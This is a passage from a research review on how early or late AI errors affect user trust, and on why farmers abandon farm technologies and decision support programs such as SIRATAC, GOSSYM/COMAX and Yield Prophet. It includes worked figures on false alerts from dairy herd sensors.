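The best recent evidence for a recency effect comes from Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine working with an AI classifier, either as military staff looking for security risks or as social media moderators looking for images that could harm children. Each person saw 14 images. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, while the rest saw no errors. This false alarm was either severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

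Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, so timing alone made little difference. Severe late errors damaged trust most. Trust averaged 2.72 after them, compared with 3.35 after mild late errors. The effect was strongest in the military scenario. Among the social media moderators, no differences between conditions were statistically significant, and some forgave an early error completely. One wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

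This is modest support for recency. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was not (p = 0.08). Freel and colleagues do not list the most direct comparison, between a severe military error in first place and one in last place, among the significant differences. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

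Studies of people working with robots have also produced conflicting results. Freel and colleagues describe one in which a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust, and seemed less competent, than one that failed at the beginning or in the middle. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors did more damage at the beginning. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a third, by Desai and colleagues, in which early unreliability also had the greater effect.

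An older experiment, reported in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), is closer to farming. People operated a simulated farm vehicle and did a second task by hand while an imperfect alarm warned them of obstacles. The alarm's errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. The more recent the errors were, the less people trusted the alarm and the less reliable they thought it was. People who had driven real farm vehicles were less likely than others to rely on the alarm. The experiment did not test advice about crops, but this last result suggests that farmers may trust their own eyes more than students do.

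### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict may come from when researchers ask about trust. Freel and colleagues asked straight after the last image, when a late error was only moments old and no run of correct answers had followed it. If late errors reduce trust only temporarily, as *When Algorithms Err* reports, they will appear more harmful than early errors at that point but may appear less harmful a week later. Asking the same people again after a delay would test this.

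The experiments also differ in how many errors people saw. A trained participant who sees 21 wrong insect names in a row at the start has good reason to stop paying attention, and may then miss the improvement. Someone who sees one false alarm in 14 images has little reason to do so. This could explain why the insect experiment found signs of a lasting first impression and the false-alarm experiment did not.

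Long runs of errors can also make a tool seem to have changed. If a classifier is wrong 21 times and then right 19 times, a sensible person might conclude that someone has fixed it and judge it by its latest answers. By that reasoning, trained participants who saw the wrong names first should have ended with more trust than the others. Their lower accuracy estimates are therefore stronger evidence of a first-impression effect than they would be if the errors had been scattered. In the house experiment, people did seem to give an improving system credit, and Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the system appeared to be learning.

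Severity made late errors worse in the false-alarm experiment, but in Rossi's robot experiment severe errors did more harm when they came early. Severity probably amplifies an order effect that has some other cause.

People also have to recognise an error before its timing can matter, which is the most likely reason novices in the insect experiment showed no order effect. It is less clear whether people reduce their reliance more after errors on tasks that should be easy for the tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used generative AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This does not contradict the finding about blatant mistakes, because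 a mistake on an easy task isn't always easy to spot.

Finally, the experiments gave people different amounts of freedom. In the house experiment, people could ignore the tool, and the order of good and bad sessions had no clear effect on later use. This agrees with the finding that timing stops mattering when people have more control. Control can explain why early errors are sometimes no more harmful than late ones, but not why late errors are sometimes more harmful.

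### Replications with language models

The insect, cooking and house experiments predate ChatGPT, and none of their systems could hold a conversation. Recent experiments with chatbots have mostly varied how often the AI is wrong. Jones and colleagues' experiment with a persuasive assistant and the diagram experiment both did this, so neither shows whether a given number of errors does more harm if made at the start.

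The stock-market experiment comes closest to a replication because Herold and colleagues included pairs of records with the same results in reverse order. For example, one record might begin with five failures and the other end with them. The number of successes affected whether people relied on the AI's next prediction far more than the order did, which made almost no difference. If anything, people were slightly less likely to rely on the AI when its successes were recent, perhaps because they expected its luck to turn.

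These participants saw all eight results at once. They didn't have to remember the first result or decide what it meant, and they couldn't stop looking after a bad start. If order has little effect under those conditions, the order effects in other experiments may come from experiencing the results one at a time, with imperfect memory and attention. An experiment that presented the same record both ways would be needed to confirm this.

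People can also form a first impression of an AI system before it gives its first answer. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, tested a simulated system that gave feedback on practice job interviews. People who read that it used an advanced AI model agreed more with its feedback, and were more willing to use it, than people who read that it used a basic one. In terms of the updating rule, the description probably changed their starting estimate. Similarly, a farmer who hears about a chatbot from an enthusiastic official may need to see more errors before losing trust in it than one who hears about it from a sceptical neighbour.

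### From a short session to a growing season

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects of early or late errors persist from one season to the next. The false-alarm experiment took about 14 minutes, and even the house experiment was over within a week. A recency effect that depends on a fresh memory of the error may disappear by the next planting, when every error from last season is months old. A bad first impression could also fade by then, or it could grow stronger as the farmer retells the story to neighbours.

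The stakes were also small. Participants worked for course credit, a small fee or a bonus of 25 pence. The military errors were imaginary, but the severe ones still reduced trust the most. The severity of a real loss could easily matter more than its timing, so a farmer who loses a field in the third year may react more strongly than one who gets a harmless wrong answer in the first week.

House hunters could check a suggestion within a minute, but farmers can rarely check advice about fertiliser or disease that quickly. For much farm advice, a better comparison is the novices in the insect experiment, who kept trusting a system they saw fail more than half the time.

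The biggest difference from farming is that most participants had to keep looking at the system's answers. In the insect and false-alarm experiments, participants who stopped trusting the system after its first answer still saw all the later ones, whereas a farmer who deletes the app sees no more. Such experiments therefore rule out the hot stove effect by design and may understate how much lasting harm early errors do on farms.

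Farmers are always free to reject advice, so the finding about control seems to support the opposite conclusion. But a farmer can reject one piece of advice and still see the next. The forecast service in Karnataka kept calling the coffee growers whether or not they had trusted the last forecast. A chatbot usually gives no advice until the farmer asks, so a farmer who has stopped asking is much less likely to find out that it has improved.

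## Why farmers abandon technologies they have tried

The experiments with AI lasted a week at most, while records of farm technology cover years and include many farmers who tried a seed, a hormone or a way of planting and then gave it up. The farmers who explained their decisions mostly cited work and money, but few researchers recorded how the first season went. If most farmers who quit did so because of bad first results, early errors would probably drive farmers away from chatbots too.

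### How many farmers quit

Many farmers in Madagascar gave up the System of Rice Intensification, a method that greatly increases rice yields and needs no new seed or chemicals. Farmers transplant single seedlings early and far apart, weed often, and let the field dry out from time to time so the roots get air. In three earlier studies, average yields were 6.2 to 6.8 tonnes per hectare with this method and 2.0 to 3.4 tonnes with traditional ones. Moser and Barrett (2003), in *The Complex Dynamics of Smallholder Technology Adoption*, counted every household in five villages where a local charity had promoted the method. A quarter had tried it but only 15% still used it, so 40% of those who tried it had quit.

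American dairy farmers can inject their cows with rBST, a growth hormone that raises milk production. *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin* (An, 2008) analysed a 2005 national survey of 1,426 conventional dairies. About 17% were using the hormone, and more than 29% of those that had ever used it had stopped.

American cotton growers less often gave up precision soil sampling, which means testing the soil in many parts of a field separately so that each part gets the fertiliser it needs. *Adoption and Abandonment of Precision Soil Sampling in Cotton Production*, by Walton, Roberts and colleagues, reports a 2005 mail survey of growers in 11 southeastern states. Of the 335 growers who had adopted precision sampling, 56 had stopped.

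The steepest declines in use come from a small survey in Ghana. Acheampong, Bonsu and colleagues (2016), in *Disadoption of Improved Agronomic practices in Cowpea and Maize*, asked 100 farm households about methods that researchers had introduced in the 1990s. The share of households planting in rows had fallen from 99% to 53%, and the share using poultry manure from 77% to 10%.

| Technology and place | Source of the figures | Share of past and present users who had quit |
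|---|---|---|
| Rice intensification, Madagascar | Census of five villages | 40% (19% to 100% by village) |
| rBST, United States | National survey of dairies | Over 29% (19% to 46% by region) |
| Precision soil sampling, US cotton | Mail survey, 10% response | 17% |
| Row planting, Ghana | Interviews with 100 households | About 46% |
| Poultry manure, Ghana | Same interviews | About 87% |

The Ghanaian percentages are accurate only if no household took up either method for the first time in the meantime. Measures of abandonment should also count only people who had used the technology. Acheampong and colleagues list 94% of households under "discontinuous use" of cover crops, but only 13% had ever planted them.

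Abandonment rates are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. Acheampong and colleagues cite a study in Honduras in which farmers gave up rotating maize with legumes at a rate of 10% a year. At that rate, 19% would have quit after two years and 41% after five, so the timing of a survey alone can change how successful a technology looks.

*Why do smallholder farmers dis-adopt conservation agriculture?* (Chinseu, Dougill and Stringer, 2019), the main study in Malawi, drew on 300 survey responses and eight group discussions. These can help explain why farmers quit, but not how many did, because the researchers agreed to recruit equal numbers of farmers who had quit and farmers who had not. This was to reassure the method's promoters, who were nervous that research on quitting might put off their donors.

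### Work, money and free inputs

The Madagascar method takes 19% to 54% more labour than traditional rice growing, and most of the extra work is weeding. Households with more adults and children were more likely to keep using it. Farmers with salaried jobs were more likely than others to try it, but also more likely to quit. Moser and Barrett think that these farmers could afford to try the method but couldn't visit their fields every day to check the water level. Few poor farmers who depended on day wages could spare the time to start, so few of them were among those who quit.

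In Ghana, researchers asked 45 farmers why they scattered their seed by hand instead of planting it in rows. Row planting involves buying rope, stretching it across the field and measuring the gaps between seeds. About 44% said it was difficult, 29% said it took too much labour, 15% said they lacked money and 11% said it took too long. These answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody gave a poor harvest as the main reason.

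In Malawi, free supplies ended before many farmers had seen any benefit. Projects gave 64% of the surveyed farmers inputs such as fertiliser, herbicide and hybrid seed in the first year. From the second year on, only 13% received them, mostly lead farmers who ran demonstration plots. Many of the others could not afford to continue. Farmers also had little help with a complicated method. Extension workers never visited 18% of them and visited another 22% once in the whole season.

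Farmers in Tanzania also abandoned innovations they considered useful, especially after a project's support ended. Richter and Fasse (2025), in *Beyond adoption*, interviewed 19 farming households and 15 other informants there about rainwater harvesting, kitchen gardens and improved stoves. The farmers mentioned time, labour and money, but also customs that could outweigh a technology's usefulness. Custom was also a problem for conservation agriculture in Malawi, because it discourages hoeing and farmers there show that they work hard by keeping their fields well hoed.

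### Technologies that worked but did not pay

A farmer who says that a method took too much labour usually means too much for what it produced. Suppose a new way of planting maize takes 20 extra days of work, and a day's work is worth 10 kg of maize. The farmer breaks even if the harvest increases by 200 kg. If it increases by only 150 kg, the farmer quits and tells a researcher that the method was too much work. If it increases by 400 kg, the farmer probably continues, although the work is the same. Disappointing harvests may therefore explain more of the quitting than farmers' answers suggest.

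The milk hormone shows that a technology can work as promised and still not be worth using. In early research, it raised milk production per cow by 10% to 20%. But An cites studies of farms in New York and Connecticut that found higher production without evidence of higher profits, and a national study that found no significant financial effect. In Wisconsin, 82% of the farmers who quit said the hormone was not cost-effective for them. Connecticut farmers who quit produced less milk than those who continued but made more profit overall. For many of these farmers, who had tested the hormone on their own cows, quitting was probably the right decision.

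The hormone may have been more profitable on some farms than on others. In An's data, farmers who milked three times a day, used computerised feeding or kept records for each cow were less likely to stop using it. The records could have helped them see which cows responded to the hormone, or they could be a sign of a well-run dairy.

Profitability may also explain who gave up fertiliser and improved seed in Ethiopia. *Disadoption, Substitutability, and Complementarity of Agricultural Technologies* reports that farmers were less likely to abandon them on flatter plots, on black or brown soil, and where they had access to water. Fertiliser probably pays more on such land. Farmers were also less likely to abandon them on plots close to home or to an extension centre, perhaps because they had less to carry or could get advice more easily. These are correlations, and they don't show what happened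 in the first season.

The evidence of disappointment is clearer in Malawi. Promoters of conservation agriculture advertised higher yields, but these often take years to appear. Some farmers spread a thick mulch, found that little of their maize came up, and had to plant again. One woman who had quit said that the herbicide killed her whole pumpkin crop along with the weeds, leaving only the maize. Malawian farmers traditionally grow pumpkins among their maize, and the fruit helps feed families in the hungry months. The project had required farmers to spray, so her loss resulted from bad advice.

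Not every disappointed farmer quit. One man complained that even after five years he needed chemical fertiliser to avoid a miserable harvest, but he was still practising the method. Chinseu and colleagues found that 34% of farmers had started mainly to keep moisture in the soil and only 15% to increase yields. A farmer who wants protection from dry spells can be satisfied with a method even if it doesn't deliver the advertised yields.

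### Why quitting is hard to interpret

The reasons farmers give depend on how researchers ask. In the Malawi questionnaire, only 3% of farmers named poor emergence under mulch as a problem, yet it came up repeatedly in the group discussions. The questionnaire may have missed a common problem, or a few vivid stories in the groups may have prompted other farmers to tell their own. Farmers also have to remember a decision that may be years old, and it is easier to tell a stranger that they lacked labour than to admit they made a mistake.

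Some farmers, called pseudo-adopters, use a technology to get something that comes with it and never intend to continue. In the Malawi survey, 22% said they had started to improve their soil, but the group discussions suggested that most participants had started for the fertiliser that projects had promised. In Madagascar, some farmers tried the rice method to please the extension agent. When these farmers quit, they may not have changed their minds about the technology. A farmer who downloads a chatbot because an official is signing up the whole village could also be a pseudo-adopter.

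Farmers in Madagascar who first tried the method on a very small plot were more likely to abandon it. Pseudo-adoption might explain this, but Moser and Barrett suggest instead that the method is less productive on a small area. If they are right, a cautious trial can make a good technology look worse than it is.

Many farmers also quit only partly or temporarily. In Ghana, 45% said they scattered seed whenever they were short of cash, so the same farmer might count as a user one year and a quitter the next. In Madagascar, even farmers who stayed with the rice method rarely used it on more than half of their rice land. A farmer who cuts back from half the land to a tenth still counts as a user, although that reduction may be larger than giving up a tiny trial plot.

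In the cotton survey, the longer growers had used soil sampling, the less likely they were to have abandoned it. Early experience might determine whether growers continue, as the hot stove effect suggests. But the same pattern could appear without anyone becoming more loyal with experience. If sampling pays on only some farms, growers who don't benefit will quit first, leaving mostly growers who profit from it among the long-term users.

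Moser and Barrett could partly check for this in Madagascar because they had asked 317 households about their fields in each year since 1993. Farmers with more experience of the rice method used it on a larger share of their land. But when the researchers compared each household only with itself in other years, households used the method on less land as they gained experience. More skilled or motivated farmers had probably done better with the method from the start and kept using it longer.

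No farmer in this sample went back to the method after quitting, as the hot stove effect predicts. But a family that quit because it had too few workers would also stay away if the shortage continued. The study did not record yields, so it can't show whether farmers with a poor first harvest were more likely to quit.

### A first drought with drought-tolerant maize

To find out whether a bad season changes later use, researchers need to compare farmers who had one by chance with farmers who did not. *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture* (Boucher, Carter and colleagues, 2021) reports such a comparison among almost 3,000 maize-growing households in Mozambique and Tanzania. In a third of the villages, farmers could buy drought-tolerant maize seed. In another third, they could buy the seed with insurance, which raised the price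 by about 20%. The remaining villages got no offer.

The seed protects maize against moderate mid-season drought, but a worse disaster can still destroy the crop. The insurance gave farmers replacement seed before the next planting if satellite and rainfall data implied that their area's yield had fallen below about 65% of its average. The researchers gave out small free packets of the seed in 2015–16 and offered it for sale in the next two seasons.

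In the first season of sales, 54% of households planted the seed in villages where farmers could buy it alone, and 48% did so in villages where it came with insurance. A year later, the shares fell to 49.5% and 42%. These are net changes, so more farmers may have quit than the declines suggest, with newcomers replacing some of them.

Drought had opposite effects depending on whether farmers had access to the seed. In villages without the offer, a mid-season drought cut the next season's spending on maize seed and fertiliser by about $34. After the same kind of drought, farmers in villages with the seed spent about $96 more than those farmers did, which more than made up for the cut. Boucher and colleagues also estimated what farmers would do after a severe loss:

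| Offer and previous season | Spending on maize seed and fertiliser | Maize area |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, no severe loss | $59 | 2.1 ha |
| No offer, severe loss | $4 | 1.5 ha |
| Insured seed, no severe loss | $45 | 2.1 ha |
| Insured seed, severe loss | $133 | 3.0 ha |

Boucher and colleagues think that the farmers learned from the bad season. Those who had seen the seed or insurance protect them invested more, while those who had an ordinary season saw no such benefit and began to lose interest. For this kind of technology, an uneventful first season may be more discouraging than a drought. Similarly, a farmer who sprays against blight that never comes sees no benefit from spraying.

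The evidence that farmers spent more after a shock is stronger than the evidence that they spent less without one. Among farmers who had no shock, spending fell by an estimated $11 with the seed alone and by a further $29 with insurance, but both changes could be due to chance. The results for severe losses rest on few cases. Only 6% of the insured group had such a loss in the relevant season, or about 54 households, roughly as many as the researchers surveyed in three villages. The spending figures cover all maize seed and fertiliser, so the increase doesn't show how many farmers bought the drought-tolerant seed again.

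Learning seems the most likely explanation. A drought might also remind farmers that droughts happen, but those who had suffered one in 2015–16 were no more likely to take up the seed the next season. They may have lacked the money, however. Payouts in the form of seed could also have encouraged planting, but farmers with uninsured seed increased their spending too, without receiving payouts. The study ended too soon to show whether the learning lasted.

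Among farmers without any offer, estimated spending fell from $59 to $4 after a severe loss, even though they had no new technology to blame. They had probably run out of money. So a farmer who stops buying a recommended input after a failed harvest may still trust the recommendation but be unable to afford it.

Boucher and colleagues cite an Indian trial of rice that can survive about two weeks under water. About 24% of the households that received it did not plant it again the next year, mainly because longer floods had destroyed their harvest. These households may have given up on the rice after its first failure, but any that had planned to save seed from that harvest had also lost the means to plant the variety again.

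Farmers may be more likely to keep using a technology when its benefits show up in most years. Boucher and colleagues contrast their results with a trial in Mozambique, in which a one-time subsidy for fertiliser and improved seed led to continued use that spread to other farmers. Farmers therefore don't always abandon a technology when support ends, although the experience in Malawi might suggest that they do.

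### Whether these cases are typical

*Why do farmers decide to continue?* (Nurhayati, Mohd Nawi and colleagues, 2026) reviews largely different research on why farmers continue with innovations. It includes 21 studies published over about two decades. Two-thirds were about programmes, such as organic farming or certification schemes, and 24% were about technologies. Only one, in Ireland, was about a mobile digital platform, and none came from the Americas.

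None of the disadoption studies described above is among the 21, partly because the reviewers searched for terms such as "continuance intention" and "post-adoption" but not "disadoption" or "abandonment". The review therefore can't show whether the abandonment rates in Madagascar or Ghana are typical. It does suggest that the cases here focus more on inputs and growing methods, and less on programmes, than research on continued use as a whole.

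The lack of information about first seasons seems typical. Most of the reviewed studies used regressions to relate continued use to characteristics such as age, education and farm size, or to profit, satisfaction and trust. A bad first season could affect satisfaction, but a single survey can't separate its effect from the effects of later events. Many of the studies also asked farmers whether they intended to continue, and people don't always do what they intend. Nurhayati and colleagues found no purely qualitative studies that met their criteria, so accounts like that of the woman who lost her pumpkins are rare in this literature.

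### Asking for advice and acting on it

Asking a chatbot another question takes a minute, while trying the rice method again takes another season of extra weeding. The farmers in Madagascar who never went back to the method are therefore weak evidence of how long people will avoid a chatbot. A farmer who has lost confidence in a chatbot can still ask it about a disease and compare the answer with what is in the field, without acting on it. Labour and cost are the most common reasons for abandoning other technologies, but they give farmers little reason to stop asking a chatbot questions.

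Following a chatbot's advice to weed three times or buy a fungicide takes as much labour or money as following the same advice from an extension worker. Farmers may therefore keep asking for advice but follow less of it, like the Kenyan farmer who could not afford to spray her maize.

Of these technologies, precision soil sampling is the most like advice, because it gives growers information and leaves the decision to them. Walton and colleagues found that growers were less likely to abandon it if they also varied the fertiliser rate across the field, which is how they put the information to use. A plausible explanation is that people keep using information when they can act on it, but growers who were already committed to sampling may also have been more willing to adopt variable rates. If the first explanation is right, farmers would also be more likely to abandon a chatbot if they couldn't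 buy what it recommended.

The maize trial suggests that some farmers will abandon a tool without having seen it make an error. A tool that warns of disease or drought is most useful in bad years. If the first season is uneventful, the farmer may conclude that the tool is unnecessary, even if every forecast was right. A developer who looks only for early mistakes would miss this cause.

Older records of farmers abandoning technologies become more relevant when bad advice destroys a crop, because spraying is expensive and the family may have no money left to test the next recommendation. Researchers could separate lost trust from lost money by comparing farmers who lost a crop by following a tool's advice with neighbours who lost as much to drought or pests. If both groups cut their spending equally but only the first stopped following recommendations that cost nothing to follow, the tool's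 error would be the likely cause.

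## Computer-based farm advisers before chatbots

Farmers got advice from computer programs decades before chatbots existed. Agricultural scientists call these programs decision support systems. Like today's AI tools, they left the decision to the farmer. Three of them, in Australian cotton, American cotton and Australian grain, have a long enough history to show who used them and why use fell or lasted. Most accounts come from people who built, funded or sold the programs. Wrong advice rarely appears in these accounts as a reason farmers quit, though developers may be slow to notice or report that reason.

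### SIRATAC in Australian cotton

Australian cotton growers in the 1970s were struggling to control *Helicoverpa*, a caterpillar that quickly becomes resistant to insecticide. In Western Australia's Ord River district, growers sprayed 34 times in their final season, 1974, and still harvested too little to make a profit. Scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, thought that growers elsewhere could spray less by choosing the right chemical and the right time to use it.

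*Cotton breeding & decision support* (Centre for International Economics, 2002) describes SIRATAC, a computer program for cotton growers that existed as a prototype by 1976. Growers supplied counts of the insects, flower buds and bolls in their fields. The program simulated how the pests and the cotton would develop, then recommended whether, when and where to spray, and with what.

Few growers had a personal computer, so the developers designed SIRATAC as an advisory service supported by software. Siratac Ltd began selling the service in 1981 and kept technical officers in four cotton regions. *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments* (Larsen, 1988) is the company's own account. When a spray worked poorly on a farm, the system alerted the local technical officer. Every season, staff also recalculated how well each chemical was working across all the farms and updated the program.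 They could therefore notice a failing recommendation that a single grower might have blamed on the weather.

Growers used SIRATAC on 1,100 hectares in 1980 and 48,000 in 1985. The area fell by a third in 1986, to 32,000 hectares, but recovered to 51,000 in 1987.

By 1988, about a quarter of the industry used SIRATAC and 35% had used it at some time, according to Larsen. So roughly 29% of those who had ever used it had stopped, about the same share as the American dairy farmers who gave up the milk hormone. The industry was worried enough to commission a study to explain a perceived "poor adoption rate". The Cotton Research Council's *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987) covered users, non-users and past users. Growers complained that entering the data was complex and slow, so the company introduced a hand-held terminal that they could take into the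 field.

The program seems to have been worth its price. The Centre for International Economics credits it with saving two sprays a season, worth $40 per hectare in 1990 Australian dollars, for a fee of $10.

A failed attempt to replace the software ended the service. CSIRO (1988) told growers that constant requests for changes were straining the old program and that a new version, SIRATAC Plus, would at first run only on Macintosh computers. Growers who had bought other computers could keep the old version for "a short time". But the developers did not deliver SIRATAC Plus in usable form for field testing in the 1989–90 season, and the Cotton Research and Development Corporation's *SIRATAC-PLUS* records that the project was not going ahead. Siratac Ltd closed in 1989. A small group of farmers kept using the old program until 1994, when CSIRO released a desktop successor, entomoLOGIC.

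CSIRO distributed entomoLOGIC and the later CottonLOGIC for free. According to figures that the Centre for International Economics took from a retrospective by Hearn and Bange, 46% of farmers used CottonLOGIC, but nearly half of those used it only to keep records. The number of farmers using it was therefore almost twice the number getting pest advice from it. About 70% of advisers had it, and most of those used it for pest management.

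### GOSSYM/COMAX in American cotton

GOSSYM, a mathematical model of a cotton plant, simulated growth and yield from the weather, the soil and what the grower had already done to the crop. Hodges, Whisler and colleagues explain that growers had trouble using it alone, because its interface was difficult and they did not know which simulations to run to make a decision. The developers therefore added COMAX, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules), which advised on nitrogen, irrigation and growth regulators. Lemmon's *Cotton Crop Management Expert System* describes the purpose of expert systems as replacing a human expert who is unavailable.

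Creech (1986), in *Tying Full Season Production Management with Crop Simulation*, reports two years of tests of the program on two farms, one in Mississippi and one in South Carolina. Two years later, nearly 150 farmers from California to North Carolina were using it, according to Lambert (1989), in *Crop Simulation for the Analysis and Management of Cotton Production Systems*. By 1994 it had more than 600 registered users, including researchers and extension agents as well as growers.

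Extension agents demonstrated the program to growers and used it to help them manage their crops. Supporting these users took so much of the scientists' time that administrators at the US Department of Agriculture worried about the effect on research, and a separate support unit took over. Boone, Reddy and colleagues report in *Whatever Happened to GOSSYM?* that, after a decision to privatise the unit, a company began selling the program. The company closed within about two years because it had too few customers and could not give users enough technical help.

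Use had already begun to decline before that. Boone and Porter (1997), in *Gossym/Comax*, date the peak to the early 1990s and attribute discontent with the program to the data and time it needed, the cost of hardware and software, and the lack of technical support. None of these complaints was that the advice was wrong. According to a 1996 report on the website of ICAC (2024), an intergovernmental cotton body, two independent surveys found that the program raised farmers' incomes. Growers who chose to use it may have been better managers to begin with, so the surveys may overstate the gain. Even so, it looks as though a program could earn farmers more than it cost them and still lose users.

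### Yield Prophet in Australian grain

Yield Prophet began in 2003 as a monthly fax to grain growers in north-west Victoria. CSIRO and the Birchip Cropping Group, a farmers' organisation, ran it and moved it to the web in 2004. It forecasts the yield of a particular field and leaves the grower to decide what to do.

According to Hunt, van Rees and colleagues in *Yield Prophet*, the program needs soil samples from four depths, tested for water, nitrogen, salinity and other properties, along with the soil type, daily rainfall, sowing date, variety, and every application of fertiliser or irrigation. A crop model simulates the season up to the present day, then simulates the rest of it 100 times, each time with the weather from one of the past 100 years. The grower gets a curve showing the chance of reaching each yield, and can compare up to three options, such as different amounts of nitrogen.

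The service had 47 growers in 2004 and 236 in 2005, when 38 consultants also took part. Subscribers generated 6,813 reports that year, or about 20 per paddock, mostly in August and September, when they were deciding whether to add nitrogen. After harvest, the team compared the forecasts with actual yields and sent the results to users. In 2005, 49% of the forecasts were within half a tonne per hectare of the actual yield, compared with 68% in paddocks with properly measured soil data. So part of the program's error came from the data people entered, which growers could improve.

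In *Yield Prophet 2007*, Hochman, Hunt and Long (2007) describe 2007 as an unusual year in which "playing the odds" at the start and middle of the season did not pay off. A sound forecast can still be followed by a bad outcome, as some of the coffee growers in Karnataka saw in their games. Growers who first subscribed in 2007 therefore had a bad first year, while those who joined in 2005 had already seen two seasons of forecasts. If renewal records for 2008 still exist, comparing the two groups' renewal rates would come close to a direct test of how early failure affects later reliance, provided that the groups were otherwise similar.

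Another reason for quitting was that the program might not add enough. ICT-AGRI-FOOD's *Computer Based Decision-making by Farmers and Advisors* summarises interviews with Yield Prophet users in four states. They used the program mainly for nitrogen decisions and did not rely on it alone. Some said it was very valuable, while others said it added little to their own judgement. The researchers doubted that nitrogen decisions alone would justify continuing to subscribe.

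Yield Prophet has nevertheless outlasted the two cotton programs. AIR EP's *RiskWi$e* (2026) announced Yield Prophet reports for paddocks on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula in June 2026. Some growers came to the program through an adviser. Western Australia's Department of Agriculture and Food describes one who hosted a pilot in 2009 through his agronomist and then used the program regularly. APEN, a network of extension workers, describes a 2010 survey of 27 consultants, who said that farmers might play with such programs but were more likely to ring their consultant for an answer. One consultant said that using them was "the advisor's job". A farmer may therefore rely on a program every season through a consultant without being listed as a user.

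### Stopping because the program has done its job

A grower may also stop using a program because they have learned what they wanted to know from it. Suppose a grower runs a nitrogen program for three years and notices that it recommends a heavy dressing when the soil is wet at sowing and a light one when it is dry. In the fourth year, the grower checks the soil, applies the rule and lets the subscription lapse. This useful abandonment fits neither of Rogers' two forms of discontinuance well, since the grower is not dissatisfied and has bought nothing else.

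Long (2013), in *Understanding farmer decision making and adoption behaviour*, argues from a consultant's point of view that users no longer need the tool once they have learned from it, and that advisers pass the knowledge on to others. Long had also worked on Yield Prophet, so this could be a generous explanation for lost subscriptions. Interviews with farmers give it some support, but the researchers who reported them had helped to develop Yield Prophet too.

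*Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support for managing seasonal climatic variability* (McCown, Carberry and colleagues, 2012) is a study of FARMSCAPE, the research programme that led to Yield Prophet. Scientists sat down with farmers and used a crop model to explore the farmers' decisions. The researchers recorded interviews with participants over many years. Some farmers used the simulations to make new planting rules, and later moved to a quicker, intuitive approach. McCown and colleagues report that this approach "retained decision accuracy", which matters because farmers can be confident in a rule that is wrong. These farmers had unusually close help from scientists, so someone using a program alone might learn less.

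Growers had a financial reason to stop using SIRATAC once they had learned its principles. By the estimate above, they saved $30 per hectare after paying the fee, but would save the full $40 if they could make the same decisions without the program. Larsen conceded that growers with long experience "may do just as well" and thought its principles had become well established in the industry.

Suppose 100 growers subscribe to such a program and only 40 remain after three years. Of the 60 who left, 35 still apply what they learned, 15 gave up after bad results, and 10 stopped growing the crop. The 40% retention rate looks like failure, but 75 growers are still making better decisions because of the program. The usage data would be the same if those 35 had left in disgust.

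Economists have had to guess at the difference. The Centre for International Economics assumed that SIRATAC's methods still guided decisions on 25% of the cotton area from 1990 to 1994, after the company had closed. This figure included both loyal users and former users who remembered what they had learned, but the Centre did not measure how many such people there were. Researchers could find out by showing former users several fields, asking what they would do in each, and comparing their answers with the program's.

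Growers who stop using an adviser once they have learned its rules can also rely on those rules only for a limited time. A rule about when to spray works only while the insects remain vulnerable to the spray, so SIRATAC's staff revised their figures every season. A grower who left in 1987 with a sound rule and kept using it could have been following a bad one by 1990.

### Health alerts in dairy herds

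Growers usually had to consult the crop programs to get advice, but dairy farmers receive a steady stream of it automatically. Collars, ear tags and milking machines record each cow's movement, chewing and milk production, and software alerts the farmer when a cow departs from her usual pattern. The farmer then decides whether to check on her.

How many of those alerts are true depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of sick cows that set off an alert, and specificity is the share of healthy cows that do not. The third is how common the illness is. Take 1,000 cow-days (100 cows watched for ten days), with illness on 1% of them, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

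- Cows are ill on 10 cow-days, and the system catches 9 of them.
- Cows are healthy on 990 cow-days, and the system raises a false alarm on 5% of those, or about 50.

The farmer gets about 59 alerts, of which only 9 (15%) are true, even though the system classifies 95% of cow-days correctly. A system that never sent an alert would be useless, yet it would classify 99% of cow-days correctly.

The same equipment would look much better or worse in a herd with a different rate of illness:

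| Cow-days with illness | True alerts per 1,000 cow-days | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A more sensitive system would barely help. If 1% of cows were sick and the system caught every one, it would still give about 50 false alerts for every 10 true ones. For half of the alerts to be true, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99%.

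Given these numbers, if alerts are independent, there is a 43% chance that a farmer's first five alerts will all be false, and a 19% chance that the first ten will be. A farmer who expected a "95% accurate" system might reasonably conclude that it was broken. Coffee growers in Karnataka answered fewer calls after a single false alarm, and this farmer would get about five false alarms a day. The comparison is loose, because a dairy farmer can check the cow in person, and if the farmer ignores an alert, the cow may become visibly ill, showing that the alert was correct.

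At 15%, the farmer looks at six or seven cows for each sick one. If each look takes five minutes, finding a sick cow takes about half an hour. Continuing to check is worth that time if early treatment saves the cow, but harder to justify if she would have recovered anyway.

The farmer can also check selectively. Cows fall ill more often in the weeks after calving. If illness affects 5% of cow-days in that group, about half of its alerts are true. A farmer who checks only those cows will ignore alerts from the rest of the herd, and an observer who sees the low response rate may attribute it to lost trust. To distinguish selective checking from lost trust, the observer would need to know which alerts the farmer ignored.

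### From these programs to chatbots

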